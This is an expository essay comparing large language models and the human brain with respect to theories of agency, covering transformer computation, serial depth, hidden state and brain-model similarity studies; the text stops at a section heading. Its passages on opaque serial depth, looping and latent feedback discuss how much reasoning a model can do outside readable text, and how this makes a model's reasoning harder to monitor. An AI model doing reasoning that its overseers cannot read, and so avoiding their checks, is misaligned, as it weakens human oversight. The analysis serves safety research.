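# Large language models and the human brain: differences that bear on theories of agency

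## What is being compared, and what is a theory of agency?

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts text. The human brain is an organ that keeps a body alive and moves it. They have little in common, but both now produce behaviour that looks purposeful. For example, people plan and book trips, and so do programs that run on top of an LLM. Philosophers, psychologists and economists have several theories of what makes something an agent, meaning a thing that acts rather than merely having things happen to it. They developed most of these theories with humans or other animals in mind. Whether a theory also fits LLMs depends on which human or animal features it relies on and whether LLMs have them.

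### Model, assistant, agent

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a graduate textbook, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, split the sentence "Leiden is beautiful in summer." into seven tokens: the common words stay whole, the full stop counts as one, and the rarer "Leiden" breaks into "Lei" and "den". Given the tokens so far, one run of the network (a forward pass) yields a probability for every token that could come next. After "The doctor prescribed a course of", the word "antibiotics" gets a high probability and "gravel" a tiny one. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

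P(w₁, …, wₖ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the chance of one token given all the tokens before it. A program generates text by picking a token from the distribution, adding it to the input and running the network again.

The weights determine how probable the model makes each possible next token, given the text so far. A model may have anywhere from millions to over a trillion of them, and they start out random. In pretraining, developers run the network over up to trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, which nobody has to label. An algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. The resulting model continues documents well but answers questions unreliably. It may follow a question with more questions, as an exam paper does. In post-training, developers change the weights further by training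 the model on examples of instructions with good answers. They then often use reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher reward more likely. The reward can come from a second model trained on human judgements of which answer is better. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, and what a user types goes only into the context, the text that the model can draw on for its next token.

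People use "LLM" for three different systems, and a claim about agency that holds for one can easily fail for another. The bare model is the network alone, with or without post-training. It takes in tokens and outputs probabilities for the next token. A chat assistant is a post-trained model inside a program that keeps the transcript and feeds it back at each turn. Its text presents a persona, a character with apparent traits and aims. An LLM agent also has tools and a task. Van Duijn and colleagues write this as "Agentic LLM = LLM + Harness". The harness is ordinary code that builds the prompts, passes the model's commands to a browser or a terminal, stores notes, and returns the results to the model as new input, repeating this cycle until the task ends.

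In the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton describe an agent that is asked to buy a cinema ticket. Without further prompting, it looks up showtimes and reviews, considers what the user has liked before, and pays. A bare model can only produce text about doing these things. The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, concludes that an LLM without additions lacks even minimal "efficacy", his word for affecting the world without someone else's mediation. The boundary between assistant and agent has since blurred, because many chat products now search the web and run code during a conversation.

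Adding the harness may also give a system a capacity that the bare model lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues cite the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which models failed to coordinate but played reasonably once given explicit steps for reasoning and verification. They also compare the context to working memory, the weights to long-term knowledge, and the harness's stored files to a notebook. For the cognitive capacities they review, research into the network's internal workings concerns bare models, mostly small ones. Evidence about agents in action, the systems with the best claim to agency, is almost entirely limited to observed behaviour.

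### The brain, in six parts

A human brain has 86 billion neurons and roughly 100 trillion connections, and runs on about 20 watts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*. Six of its parts or systems matter most for agency.

- The cortex, the folded outer sheet, does much of the work of perception, language, planning and voluntary movement.
- The hippocampus, a curled structure deep in each temporal lobe, lays down new memories of particular events and places.
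- The basal ganglia, clusters of cells beneath the cortex, help to settle which of several competing actions goes ahead, and they build habits.
- The dopamine system consists of small groups of cells in the midbrain that release dopamine widely, with bursts and dips that largely track whether a reward was better or worse than expected.
- The hypothalamus monitors body temperature, water, energy and hormones, and it drives hunger, thirst and the bodily responses that put imbalances right.
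- The brainstem keeps breathing and heartbeat going and controls wakefulness.

These are simplifications, since each part also does other jobs and none works alone. The parts also all run at once, so the brain regulates blood pressure and inflammation while it plans for tomorrow. Quanta Magazine describes neuromodulators, slow-acting chemicals that spread across whole regions and adapt the brain to new situations over seconds to minutes. Nothing in an LLM does the hypothalamus's job, because an LLM has no body temperature or blood sugar to regulate. One of the main disagreements among the theories is whether this matters for agency.

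### Marr's levels

If a comparison doesn't specify its level of detail, it can easily show either that a brain and an LLM are alike or that they are nothing alike. The standard remedy comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. In 1969 he published a theory of the cerebellum in which each of its 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. The theory disappointed him because, as he later wrote, even if it was right, it did not tell anyone how to program a mechanical arm. In *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of *Vision*, Marr (1982) made the same complaint about the hypothetical "grandmother cell", which fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. Finding such a cell would show that it exists, but would not explain why it is there or how the brain builds it from simpler cells.

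Marr thought there was no account of the problem that the cells were solving. His working paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (1976) still had four "nearly independent" levels of description. His later book reduced them to three, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI. The computational level covers the problem that a system solves and what an ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on. The implementation level covers the physical machinery.

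Marr used a cash register as an illustration, and *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a set of university course notes, describes it at each level. The problem is addition, whose rules include that adding zero changes nothing and that the order of the items makes no difference. The procedure is to add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The machinery is wires and transistors. A child who does sums on paper solves the same problem by the same procedure but with neurons, so the child and the cash register differ only at the third level.

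An LLM that adds correctly may solve the same problem as schoolchildren by a different method. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator*, a 2026 study of the open model Llama 3.1 8B, describes a network that represents numbers as positions on a set of circles and does a small sum on each circle in parallel. For 6 + 8, the circle of period 2 gives 0 + 0 = 0, the circle of period 5 gives 1 + 3 = 4, and the circle of period 10 gives 14, which wraps round to 4. The numbers 4, 14 and 24 all give these same three results, so the full answer depends on further circles with other periods. The network does not line up digits in columns or carry. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark examined three mid-sized LLMs and found numbers laid out along a helix. They argue that the models add by rotating this helix, like the hand of a clock. The two accounts differ in detail,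 but neither describes the method children learn at school.

Three cautions apply to this scheme. The first is that two systems may only appear to share a problem. Ku and colleagues report that when GPT-4, a model from 2023, counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 but only 17% if it was 29, presumably because "30" is more common in text. GPT-4 was still partly predicting likely text on a task that a person would do by counting. Newer models do better on such tasks, though van Duijn and colleagues note that even reasoning models remain sensitive to how probable the answer is.

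It also matters whether one is describing the training process or the trained network. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that some earlier work put the learning algorithm at the algorithmic level, whereas researchers can now study the procedures that the trained model carries out. Both descriptions of a system can be correct, even when they are quite different.

Marr's bottom level, implementation, may also be too coarse for questions about agency. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, it combines a system's intrinsic causal structure, the functions it serves in an organism, and the organism's coupling with its surroundings. Combining them is harmless when the system is a cash register, but some theories hold that a living body is part of what makes something an agent. For those theories, it makes the decisive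 difference look like a hardware detail.

### What a theory of agency is for

A theory of agency should explain the difference between what an agent does and what merely happens to it. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the leg swings without the patient doing anything. When the patient kicks a ball, the leg may swing through much the same arc, but the patient is moving it. Chai and Railton find this difference in very simple creatures. A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system, but it swims toward light, dodges threats and finds a spot on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand in the same current might trace a similar path, but only the larva's path is best explained as the use of outside input and inner resources to get something done. Chai and Railton draw the same contrast between a robot vacuum cleaner and the dust that drifts about the room.

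A theory should also help to predict behaviour. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a system has a goal when attributing the goal to it is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling what it does, and Dung adopts this view for his minimal notion of a goal. It is useful to say that a chess program wants to capture the queen, but saying that a pocket calculator wants to get the sum right adds nothing, because there is no state that the calculator keeps seeking out or restoring.

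People also hold agents responsible, by blaming or fining them, but don't treat natural events such as avalanches this way. Chai and Railton use corporations to argue that this practice does not require a human-like mind. A corporation can outlive all its members, and a court can fine it or break it up, although it has no unified psyche and no moral emotions. They suggest regulating AI agents in the same way, but one of their conditions is that the agent be susceptible to benefits and harms, so that incentives work on it. A fine works on a corporation largely because people inside it mind losing the money. It is not obvious what would play that role in an LLM agent.

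A theory of agency can serve one of these uses without serving another. Nobody holds a sponge larva responsible for what it does, and we can predict a chess program's next move without settling whether it really acts. A theory might therefore transfer to LLMs for one purpose and fail for another, so the question of whether it applies is too imprecise unless the purpose is specified.

The main theories of agency fall into four families. Belief-and-desire theories, whose best-known modern source is Donald Davidson, hold that behaviour is action when the agent's beliefs and desires cause and explain it. Planning theories, which Michael Bratman developed, hold that mature agency also requires intentions, which are commitments that settle what to do and constrain later reasoning. Self-maintenance theories, common among enactivists (who root the mind in the activity of living things), hold that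 an agent is a system that keeps itself in existence by regulating how it interacts with its surroundings, as even a bacterium does. Consistent-choice theories, from decision theory and economics, hold that anything is an agent if its choices are coherent enough that it could be maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted value of the outcomes.

### Agency by profile

All four invite a yes or a no. Chai and Railton prefer to describe a system by how far it has each of seven capacities:

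1. Representation: it detects and represents its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours open to it.
2. Goal-directedness: it has or acquires goals, or a function that assigns values, and puts its resources to work on them.
3. Expectation: it combines representation and goals to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: it selects and starts a behaviour on the basis of those values or some other criterion.
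5. Planning and self-monitoring: it forms and carries out sequences of actions over time.
6. Learning: it detects when results depart from what it expected, and revises its expectations.
7. Autonomy: it exercises the other six more or less without outside control.

Each of the seven capacities comes in degrees, so a system has a profile of seven scores, and systems need not fall into a single ranking. A motion-sensitive light switch scores very low overall. The sponge larva scores low and cannot plan at all. Humans score high on all seven and have other capacities not on the list, including episodic memory, self-reflection, emotion and self-regulation by norms. For LLMs, the profile makes it easier to say what a harness adds, which is mostly planning over many steps, feedback from results, and longer stretches of work without a human. The goals still come mostly from the people who run the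 system.

The choice of dimensions affects the conclusions, as a comparison with Dung shows. He uses five: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, by which he means acting for reasons. Efficacy, which is not a separate dimension among Chai and Railton's seven, readily distinguishes a chat assistant from an agent. It also implies that people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency, an uncomfortable result that Dung accepts. The two accounts also treat autonomy differently. Dung requires that a system can initiate its own activity, so he counts it against ChatGPT that it does nothing until prompted, whereas Chai and Railton ask how independently a system runs.

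A profile also does not settle the hardest disputes. Someone who doubts that LLMs represent or expect anything will leave those lines blank, while someone who accepts Dennett's test will fill them in from the same behaviour. A profile also does not establish how high the scores must be before a court, say, should treat the system as answerable. And we must specify what the profile describes, which for an LLM might be the weights, one running copy, or the persona in the text.

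## How does each system compute from one moment to the next?

Planning, self-monitoring and working without supervision take time, so a system's agency depends partly on what it can carry from one moment to the next. An LLM computes in separate steps, one for each token it writes, and does nothing between them, whereas a living brain computes without stopping. The two also differ in where the result of one computation can go next, and this matters more for agency than their speed or size.

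### One forward pass

Nearly all current LLMs are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer is a stack of layers, usually a few dozen to a little over a hundred. Before the first layer, the program looks up each token of the context in a table to get its embedding, a list of several thousand numbers learned in training. This list is the token's initial vector, and each layer adds new values to its numbers.

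Each layer begins with attention, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are tables with one row per token, and the layer produces them by multiplying each token's vector by three sets of weights. A token's row in Q (its query) encodes what kind of information is relevant to it. Its row in K (its key) encodes what kind of information it contains, and its row in V (its value) is that information. Multiplying Q by Kᵀ, which is K with its rows and columns swapped, compares every query with every key and gives each pair a score. The number of entries in each query or key is d, and dividing the scores by its square root stops them from growing merely because the vectors have more entries. Softmax turns each row of scores into shares that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total.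 The layer then adds up the values, weighted by these shares.

If only three earlier tokens mattered for "she" in the text "Anna filled the kettle because she", and "Anna" scored 2, "kettle" 1 and "because" 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The vector for "she" would then take in mostly information about Anna. A real layer does this many times in parallel with different weights. It also blocks the scores of later tokens, so a token's vector never includes information from the text after it.

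A feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by another table to return the vector to its original length. After the last layer, the program converts the final token's vector into probabilities for the next token and draws the next token at random from them. This draw is the only source of randomness, apart from small rounding effects in the hardware.

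### Text as the way back to the first layer

Information in a transformer travels forward through the text and up through the layers, but it cannot travel down. Suppose an 80-layer model computes an intermediate result in layer 60 while processing a token. Layers 61 to 80 can use that result at this token and every later one, but layers 1 to 60 can't use it at any later token. *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) calls such a result "depth-frozen". It can get back to layer 1 only if the model puts it into words, because the next forward pass starts from the new token's embedding.

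Each generated token passes little information to the next step. Wang and colleagues note that a token carries at most log₂ |V| bits, where |V| is the number of different tokens in the model's vocabulary. For a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is about 17 bits. The top layer's vector, which the program then discards, might hold 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits. Generated text is still a form of recurrence, because the output of one step becomes input to the next. This is why models do better on hard problems when they first write out their reasoning (a chain of thought).

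The program also keeps a KV cache between steps. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens so that the program need not compute them again. The cache adds no information, because the program could recompute the same keys and values, up to rounding, from the same text and weights. So two copies of a model with the same weights and the same context are in the same state, even if one has been in a conversation for an hour and the other has just loaded the transcript.

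### What the brain does instead

Nothing in the brain corresponds to a forward pass. Signals from the eye pass through a series of areas that respond to increasingly complex features, which inspired the networks that recognise objects in images, but connections also run backward at almost every stage. The relay between the eye and the visual cortex receives more connections from the cortex than from the eye. The results of a late stage can therefore affect an early stage within tens of milliseconds, without having to be put into words.

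The brain also has no common clock that moves all its neurons from one step to the next. Each neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse, when its own input passes a threshold. Both the timing and the rate of spikes can carry information. Quanta Magazine gives the example of a maggot neuron, with 130 inputs and 200 outputs, that fires faster the further the maggot's body stretches.

Brain activity continues without new input. People daydream in quiet rooms, and during sleep the brain produces dreams and consolidates memories. An idle LLM has no equivalent, since its weights stay in storage until a program uses them.

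Most people can keep only a handful of items in working memory, while the attention layers of a current LLM can draw on hundreds of thousands of tokens. IBM's *Why the human brain may hold the key to cheaper, smarter AI* describes a study in *Nature Neuroscience* that suggests how people cope with this limit. At the boundary between sentences or major phrases, the brain seems to compress what it has just heard into a summary and ease off predicting the next word. Nai Ding, who co-wrote the study, thinks prediction eases off because compression uses resources it would need. Randy Harris, a professor of rhetoric, suspects that listeners are simply more open-minded about what comes next once a phrase is over. In either case, people mostly keep the gist and lose the wording, whereas a transformer keeps every token available and needs a lot of computation to relate them all.

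### Size and energy

The usual figures for the brain are uncertain. The count of 86 billion neurons comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains by Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, which found a spread of about 8 billion either way. Estimates of the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, run from 100 trillion to a quadrillion. Estimates of computing power vary far more. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith put the computation needed to match the brain at roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations per second, and he did not rule out values outside that range. The estimate depends heavily on how much of a neuron's chemistry one thinks is relevant to the task.

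An LLM needs roughly two operations per active weight for each token. If it has 100 billion active weights and writes 50 tokens a second, it performs about 10¹³ operations per second, the bottom of Carlsmith's range. I wouldn't conclude much from this match, or from comparing weights with synapses one for one, because synapses, unlike the weights of a model in use, change over time.

The brain uses 20 watts, which is 10 joules for half a second of thought and about half a kilowatt-hour a day. A single data-centre chip can draw over 700 watts, and a large model needs several of them, though they serve many users at once. The brain therefore uses less power while it runs, but there is no agreed figure for energy per unit of work. Quanta Magazine reports that there is also no agreement on what to count as the brain's training, which could be one lifetime of learning or hundreds of millions of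 years of evolution.

### Counting steps in sequence

Some problems require a long chain of steps, each of which depends on the result of the one before. Serial depth is the length of the longest such chain in a computation. In a 100-layer model, one forward pass is 100 layers deep. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the chain can run through 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 layers.

The classic estimate for the brain comes from the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard. They argued in 1982 that neurons need a few milliseconds to respond, so a person who recognises a face or a word in half a second has used only about 100 sequential steps. By this count, half a second of human thought takes about as many sequential steps as one forward pass. At 5 milliseconds per step, the brain would need 500 seconds, or a little over eight minutes, to go through as many steps as a model does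 in producing the 1,000 tokens.

Layers and neural steps are only roughly comparable, since a layer and a neuron do different amounts of computation. According to Quanta Magazine, an artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of one biological neuron. If so, 100 neural steps might be equivalent to 500 to 800 layers. The comparison is more informative about when the chain of steps has to pass through words. The LLM must pass its results through a token after every 100 layers, while the brain can keep computing for minutes without saying or writing anything.

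Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) make this idea precise in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They break a network down into simple operations, most of which combine two numbers, and measure the longest chain of operations that contains no human-readable step. Adding eight numbers has a depth of three, because four additions can be done at once, then two, then one. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds on this depth of 4,490 for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest they examined.

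Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different rules and offer a rule of thumb for standard transformers:

depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

Here L is the number of layers, d is the length of a token's vector (in the attention formula, it was the length of a key), S is the number of tokens in the context, and the brackets mean rounding up. With 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a context of 131,072 tokens, this gives 100 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 8,600 sequential operations per token. Over 1,000 tokens, the full chain can reach 8.6 million operations, but any stretch longer than 8,600 passes through the text. Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight reasoning model with more than 17,000 sequential operations per token, and depth has grown slowly in recent years.

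Limited depth restricts what a model can compute in a single pass. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) reports that, if standard conjectures in complexity theory hold, transformers with a fixed number of layers cannot solve certain sequential problems on long inputs, such as tracking a ball under one of five cups through a long series of swaps. Depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length is enough to solve them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that planning in uncertain environments also seems to require deep computation, so they expect a model to struggle to do much planning within one forward pass. These results describe limits as inputs grow indefinitely, so they don't rule out short plans within a pass. But they suggest that a long plan has to appear in the text at some point, at least in part.

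### Thinking of a number

People sometimes say that an LLM has no internal state. A simple test is to ask a chat assistant to think of a number from 1 to 10 and keep it secret. Suppose it replies "Done" without any hidden reasoning, and the user then asks whether the number is above 5. The model computes the probability of "yes" from a transcript that contains the request, the word "Done" and the new question. That transcript is the same whether the number is supposed to be 3 or 8, so the probability is also the same.

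*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves that an assistant that draws only on the public conversation cannot both leave the secret open and guarantee answers that fit one fixed secret. The proof assumes that there were at least two possible secrets. A model whose weights always led it to the number 7 could answer every question consistently, because it would arrive at 7 again on each new pass over the transcript. But anyone with a copy of that model could discover the number by asking the copy.

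Reasoning models can write "I'll take 7" in hidden text before they reply, but the model can't read that choice later if the program discards the hidden text after each turn. Baldelli and colleagues describe this as standard in chat interfaces, and they document the failure in versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude from late 2025.

In a larger test, four open-weight models hosted games of Hangman, in which a player guesses a secret word letter by letter. After four turns, a program split the conversation into several copies. It asked for the word in one copy, and in the others it asked about candidate words that fitted the letters revealed so far. A model passed if it confirmed its own word and rejected the rest. Across 50 games per condition, the models passed 2% to 12% of the time when the program discarded their reasoning and 82% to 98% of the time when it kept the reasoning. With a short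 private note that they rewrote each turn, they passed 76% to 100% of the time. With four existing memory systems, which mostly store and retrieve what the conversation already contains, they passed no more than 14% of the time.

The models failed in different ways. One often denied every candidate, including the word it had just named, while a larger one tended to confirm several. Private text wasn't always enough to prevent failure. When the models played a patient with a hidden illness so that a medical student could practise diagnosis, scores ranged from 16% to 82% even when the reasoning was kept.

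The bare model has an enormous internal state during a forward pass, so the claim that an LLM has no internal state is too broad. Between turns, a plain chat assistant has no state beyond what the transcript and weights determine. An LLM agent with private notes does keep hidden information between turns, but in a text file. A person who thinks of a number can hold it in ongoing brain activity without writing it down.

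### Designs that add recurrence

Since 2025, developers have tried several ways to loosen these limits. One is to run each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka describes two small models that do this. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, uses its 22 layers twice, and ByteDance's Ouro-Thinking 2.6B uses its 48 layers four times, for a total depth of 192. Looping seems to help with reasoning more than with knowledge. In one set of experiments he reviews, it improved multi-step mathematics but left the amount of stored information nearly unchanged. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) found that some models benefit from looping even when they weren't trained to use it. In models that had gained layers during training, repeating a middle block of layers improved results on simple reasoning tasks by up to a factor of two.

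The most capable systems may already use looping. Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, *The Information* reported that the model loops. OpenAI has not confirmed this. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of its current frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka thinks looping is likely but doubts that it hides much reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues are more worried. They note that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models and that greater depth could be part of the reason, though the cause is unclear. They estimate that even doubling the depth would equal years of growth under the ordinary design.

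Another approach sends information from late layers directly back to early ones. The full-bandwidth transformer of Wang and colleagues combines each sampled token with the top layer's vector from the previous step and feeds the result into layer 1. Models of this kind with 1 billion weights matched or came close to standard models trained on about 1.5 times as much text. They also wrote shorter reasoning, as one would expect if some of the computation had moved into the vectors. Raschka notes, however, that the reasoning was no longer shorter after instruction tuning.

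Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Latent Feedback*, found that the top layer isn't the best source of feedback, probably because its vector is specialised for predicting the next token. In their design, each part of each layer can read the outputs of deeper layers from the previous token. Average accuracy on seventeen benchmarks rose from 45.1% to 47.0% in a model with 4 billion weights. This modest gain in a small model doesn't show how much hidden reasoning a large one would do.

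Diffusion models draft a whole block of text at once and then revise it repeatedly. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a Google model that takes up to 48 such steps, though usually 12 to 16. If people can read the intermediate drafts, the model's opaque depth is only about 1.1 times that of a comparable standard model, but if they can't, the depth is multiplied by roughly the number of steps. Whether people can read the intermediate steps also matters for models that reason entirely in vectors and write nothing until the end. If the 100-layer model from the earlier example worked this way, it could run its whole chain of 100,000 layers before writing any text.

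Feedback between tokens gives a model a richer state, but does not by itself let it keep a secret number. If chance enters only when the program draws a token, replaying the same tokens through the same process will reproduce that state. To make a free and lasting choice, the program needs something random that it keeps out of the public transcript, which it could store permanently as text or as vectors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a model that reads vectors from a permanent store, processes them further and writes them back. Its opaque depth has no fixed limit, because each round of processing can build on all the earlier ones. Of these designs, this one comes closest to the brain's ability to develop a thought over days without expressing it.

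### Starting and persisting

A forward pass runs only when a program calls for it. With a chat assistant, the user's message triggers the call. With an LLM agent, the harness keeps making calls, so the activity can continue for hours without a human. An agent with access to a scheduler can also arrange its own next run. Dung's requirement that an agent initiate its own activity therefore counts much more heavily against the chat assistant than against such an agent. People don't decide to switch on their brains either, but a running brain can turn to something new without an outside prompt, as when someone remembers an errand in the shower. An LLM agent can do something similar only while its harness keeps making calls.

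Brains and LLMs also differ in how they retain decisions. Someone who decides at breakfast to apologise to a friend can keep that decision in memory through a day of unrelated work without telling anyone. A standard LLM agent's fixed weights supply general tendencies, but a particular decision lasts only if it is in the context or a stored file, or if the model would reach it again from the text there. Anyone who can edit that text can therefore remove the decision and leave the model with no record of having made it.

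## Do similar patterns of activity mean that the two work alike?

An LLM and a brain compute very differently, yet researchers can use an LLM's internal activity to predict a person's brain activity when both receive the same sentences. Two systems can have similar activity for many reasons, so this doesn't establish that they process language in the same way, though some people take it as a sign that they do. If LLMs did share the brain's mechanisms, there would be more reason to apply theories of human agency to them, but most comparisons so far concern language rather than action.

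### Predicting a brain from a model

In a typical experiment, people read or listen to text while researchers record their brain activity. Functional MRI (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and electrodes pick up electrical activity more directly. The researchers run the same text through an LLM and save the numbers that some part of it computes. For each voxel, they then look for a weighted sum of those numbers that comes close to the voxel's response. The usual method, ridge regression, finds the weights w that minimise

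Σᵢ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

Here yᵢ is the voxel's response to sentence i, xᵢ is the list of numbers from the model for that sentence, and w · xᵢ is the weighted sum of those numbers. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a regression with hundreds of weights could fit the random noise in a few hundred responses.

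The researchers then use the weights to predict responses to text they did not use in the fitting, and correlate the predictions with the measured responses. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. Because brain recordings are noisy, even a perfect model would score below 1. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Cognition*, estimate this limit, called the noise ceiling, by predicting one participant's responses from everyone else's and extrapolating to an unlimited number of other participants. They divide the model's correlation by the ceiling, so a model that scores 0.2 against a ceiling of 0.4 gets 50%.

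In 2021, Martin Schrimpf and colleagues compared 43 language models with recordings of brain activity in people reading and listening. They reported that the best models predicted nearly all of the explainable variation in some datasets. Models that were better at predicting the next word tended to match the brain better, which suggested that the brain's language areas might also predict the next word. Two separate studies in 2022, one by Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King and the other by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, also reported partial similarities between brains and language models.

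Some of this success depended on how researchers chose the test sentences. One widely used dataset consists of short passages on 24 topics. If researchers set aside test sentences at random, they fit the regression to other sentences from the same passages. When AlKhamissi and colleagues set aside whole topics instead, the models' raw scores fell by half.

### What the match consists of

AlKhamissi and colleagues also asked when during training the similarity appears. They tested eight versions of Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, each at 34 points in its training. They compared the models with five sets of brain recordings, focusing on the language network, a group of frontal and temporal areas, mostly on the left, that respond more to sentences than to lists of nonsense words.

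Untrained models with random weights scored about half as well as trained ones. They seem to do this mainly by mixing information from earlier words into later ones, since even a plain average of the words' vectors did better than the last word's vector alone. During training, the similarity barely changed over the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply, peaked at around 8 billion, and stayed level for the remaining 290 billion or so.

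The models kept improving at physical, social and commonsense reasoning during that long plateau. Their grasp of grammar, such as subject-verb agreement, levelled off early, as the similarity did. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the match mainly reflects knowledge of linguistic rules. I think this is plausible but not proven, because any skill that models acquire early would produce a similar curve. Kauf and colleagues, in *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, altered the sentences and attributed the match mostly to the meanings of the words. On either account, a modern LLM develops most of the abilities that make it useful as an agent after its similarity to the language network has stopped growing.

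Larger models did not reliably match the brain better once AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same number of features from each model. *Do Large Language Models Mirror Cognitive Language Processing?* (2024) compared 23 models and did find more similarity in larger ones, as well as in those with more training data or with alignment training. That study used a different measure, representational similarity analysis, which AlKhamissi and colleagues found worse at distinguishing real text from random tokens. Neither result settles how size affects the match in the largest current models.

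The link with next-word prediction also weakened as training went on. Researchers measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Surprisal is 1 bit for a word with a probability of one half and about 10 bits for a word with a probability of one in a thousand. People generally read surprising words more slowly. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared the models' surprisal with the reading times of 180 people. Early in training, models that predicted words better also matched both reading times and brain activity better. These relationships faded after about 2 billion tokens, probably because the models had become better than people at guessing the next word and were using statistical patterns that people don't.

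Electrical recordings also show a partial match. The N400 is a brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word and is larger when the word is unexpected. According to *Tracking Lexical and Semantic Prediction Error Underlying the N400*, surprisal from language models accounts for many N400 results but overestimates the response in some cases and underestimates it in others, for example with certain grammatical errors.

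The brain also seems to predict less at the boundaries between phrases, as the previous section described. Nai Ding and colleagues inferred this in their *Nature Neuroscience* study because the brain responded less strongly to surprisal when a word began a new sentence or major phrase than when it continued one. ESI (2026), a Frankfurt neuroscience institute that took part in the study, concludes that syntax limits when and how much the brain predicts. A standard LLM predicts the next word at these boundaries just as it does elsewhere. If Ding is right that the brain is busy compressing what it has just heard, next-word prediction is only part of what the brain's language system does, though it is all that pretraining directly rewards in an LLM.

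### Who did what to whom

Most natural sentences differ from one another in their words, so a model can match the brain fairly well without representing how the words fit together. For *When word order matters* (2025, revised May 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki wrote 108 sentences to separate the effects of words and structure. One was "the cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Swapping "cameraman" and "director" changes the event without changing which words are used. Thirty people read each sentence four times in a 7-tesla MRI scanner.

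Fodor and colleagues used representational similarity analysis. They measured how similar the brain's responses to each pair of sentences were, did the same for each computer model, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Across all 5,778 pairs of the 108 sentences, every type of model matched the brain to some degree. But the sentences came in six groups, with most words shared within each group, and the results were different for the 918 pairs within those groups. The table shows how the models' similarities for these pairs correlated with brain activity in the language network and with average similarity ratings from online volunteers.

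| Source of the similarities | Correlation with brain activity | Correlation with people's ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the word meanings, ignoring order | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of the relations between words | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid of word meanings and roles | 0.070 | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate each pair | – | 0.838 |

The transformers treated sentences with swapped roles as too similar. The hybrid, which separately stores who acts, who receives and so on, did better. However, all the correlations with brain activity were small, and on these pairs the correlation for people's own similarity ratings was close to zero. Those ratings scored no better than the hybrid, even though the people in the scanner presumably understood the sentences. A low score on this test therefore cannot by itself show that a system misses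 who did what to whom.

GPT-4's ratings support the same caution, since they agreed with human judgements better than any other method's. The hybrid relies on GPT-4 to identify each word's role. Fodor and colleagues say that transformers represent sentence structure and can use it, but don't combine it with word meaning in a single representation the way the brain does. The test also reduces each sentence to one vector, whereas a running LLM keeps a separate vector for every token and might represent the roles in those vectors.

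Irrelevant features can easily produce a match. Fodor and colleagues found that many brain areas responded similarly to two sentences whenever both were long, so a model that recorded only length would have matched part of the data. Their main results held after they corrected for this effect, but such features are much harder to find and remove in experiments with natural stories.

### Whether the brain-like parts do the work

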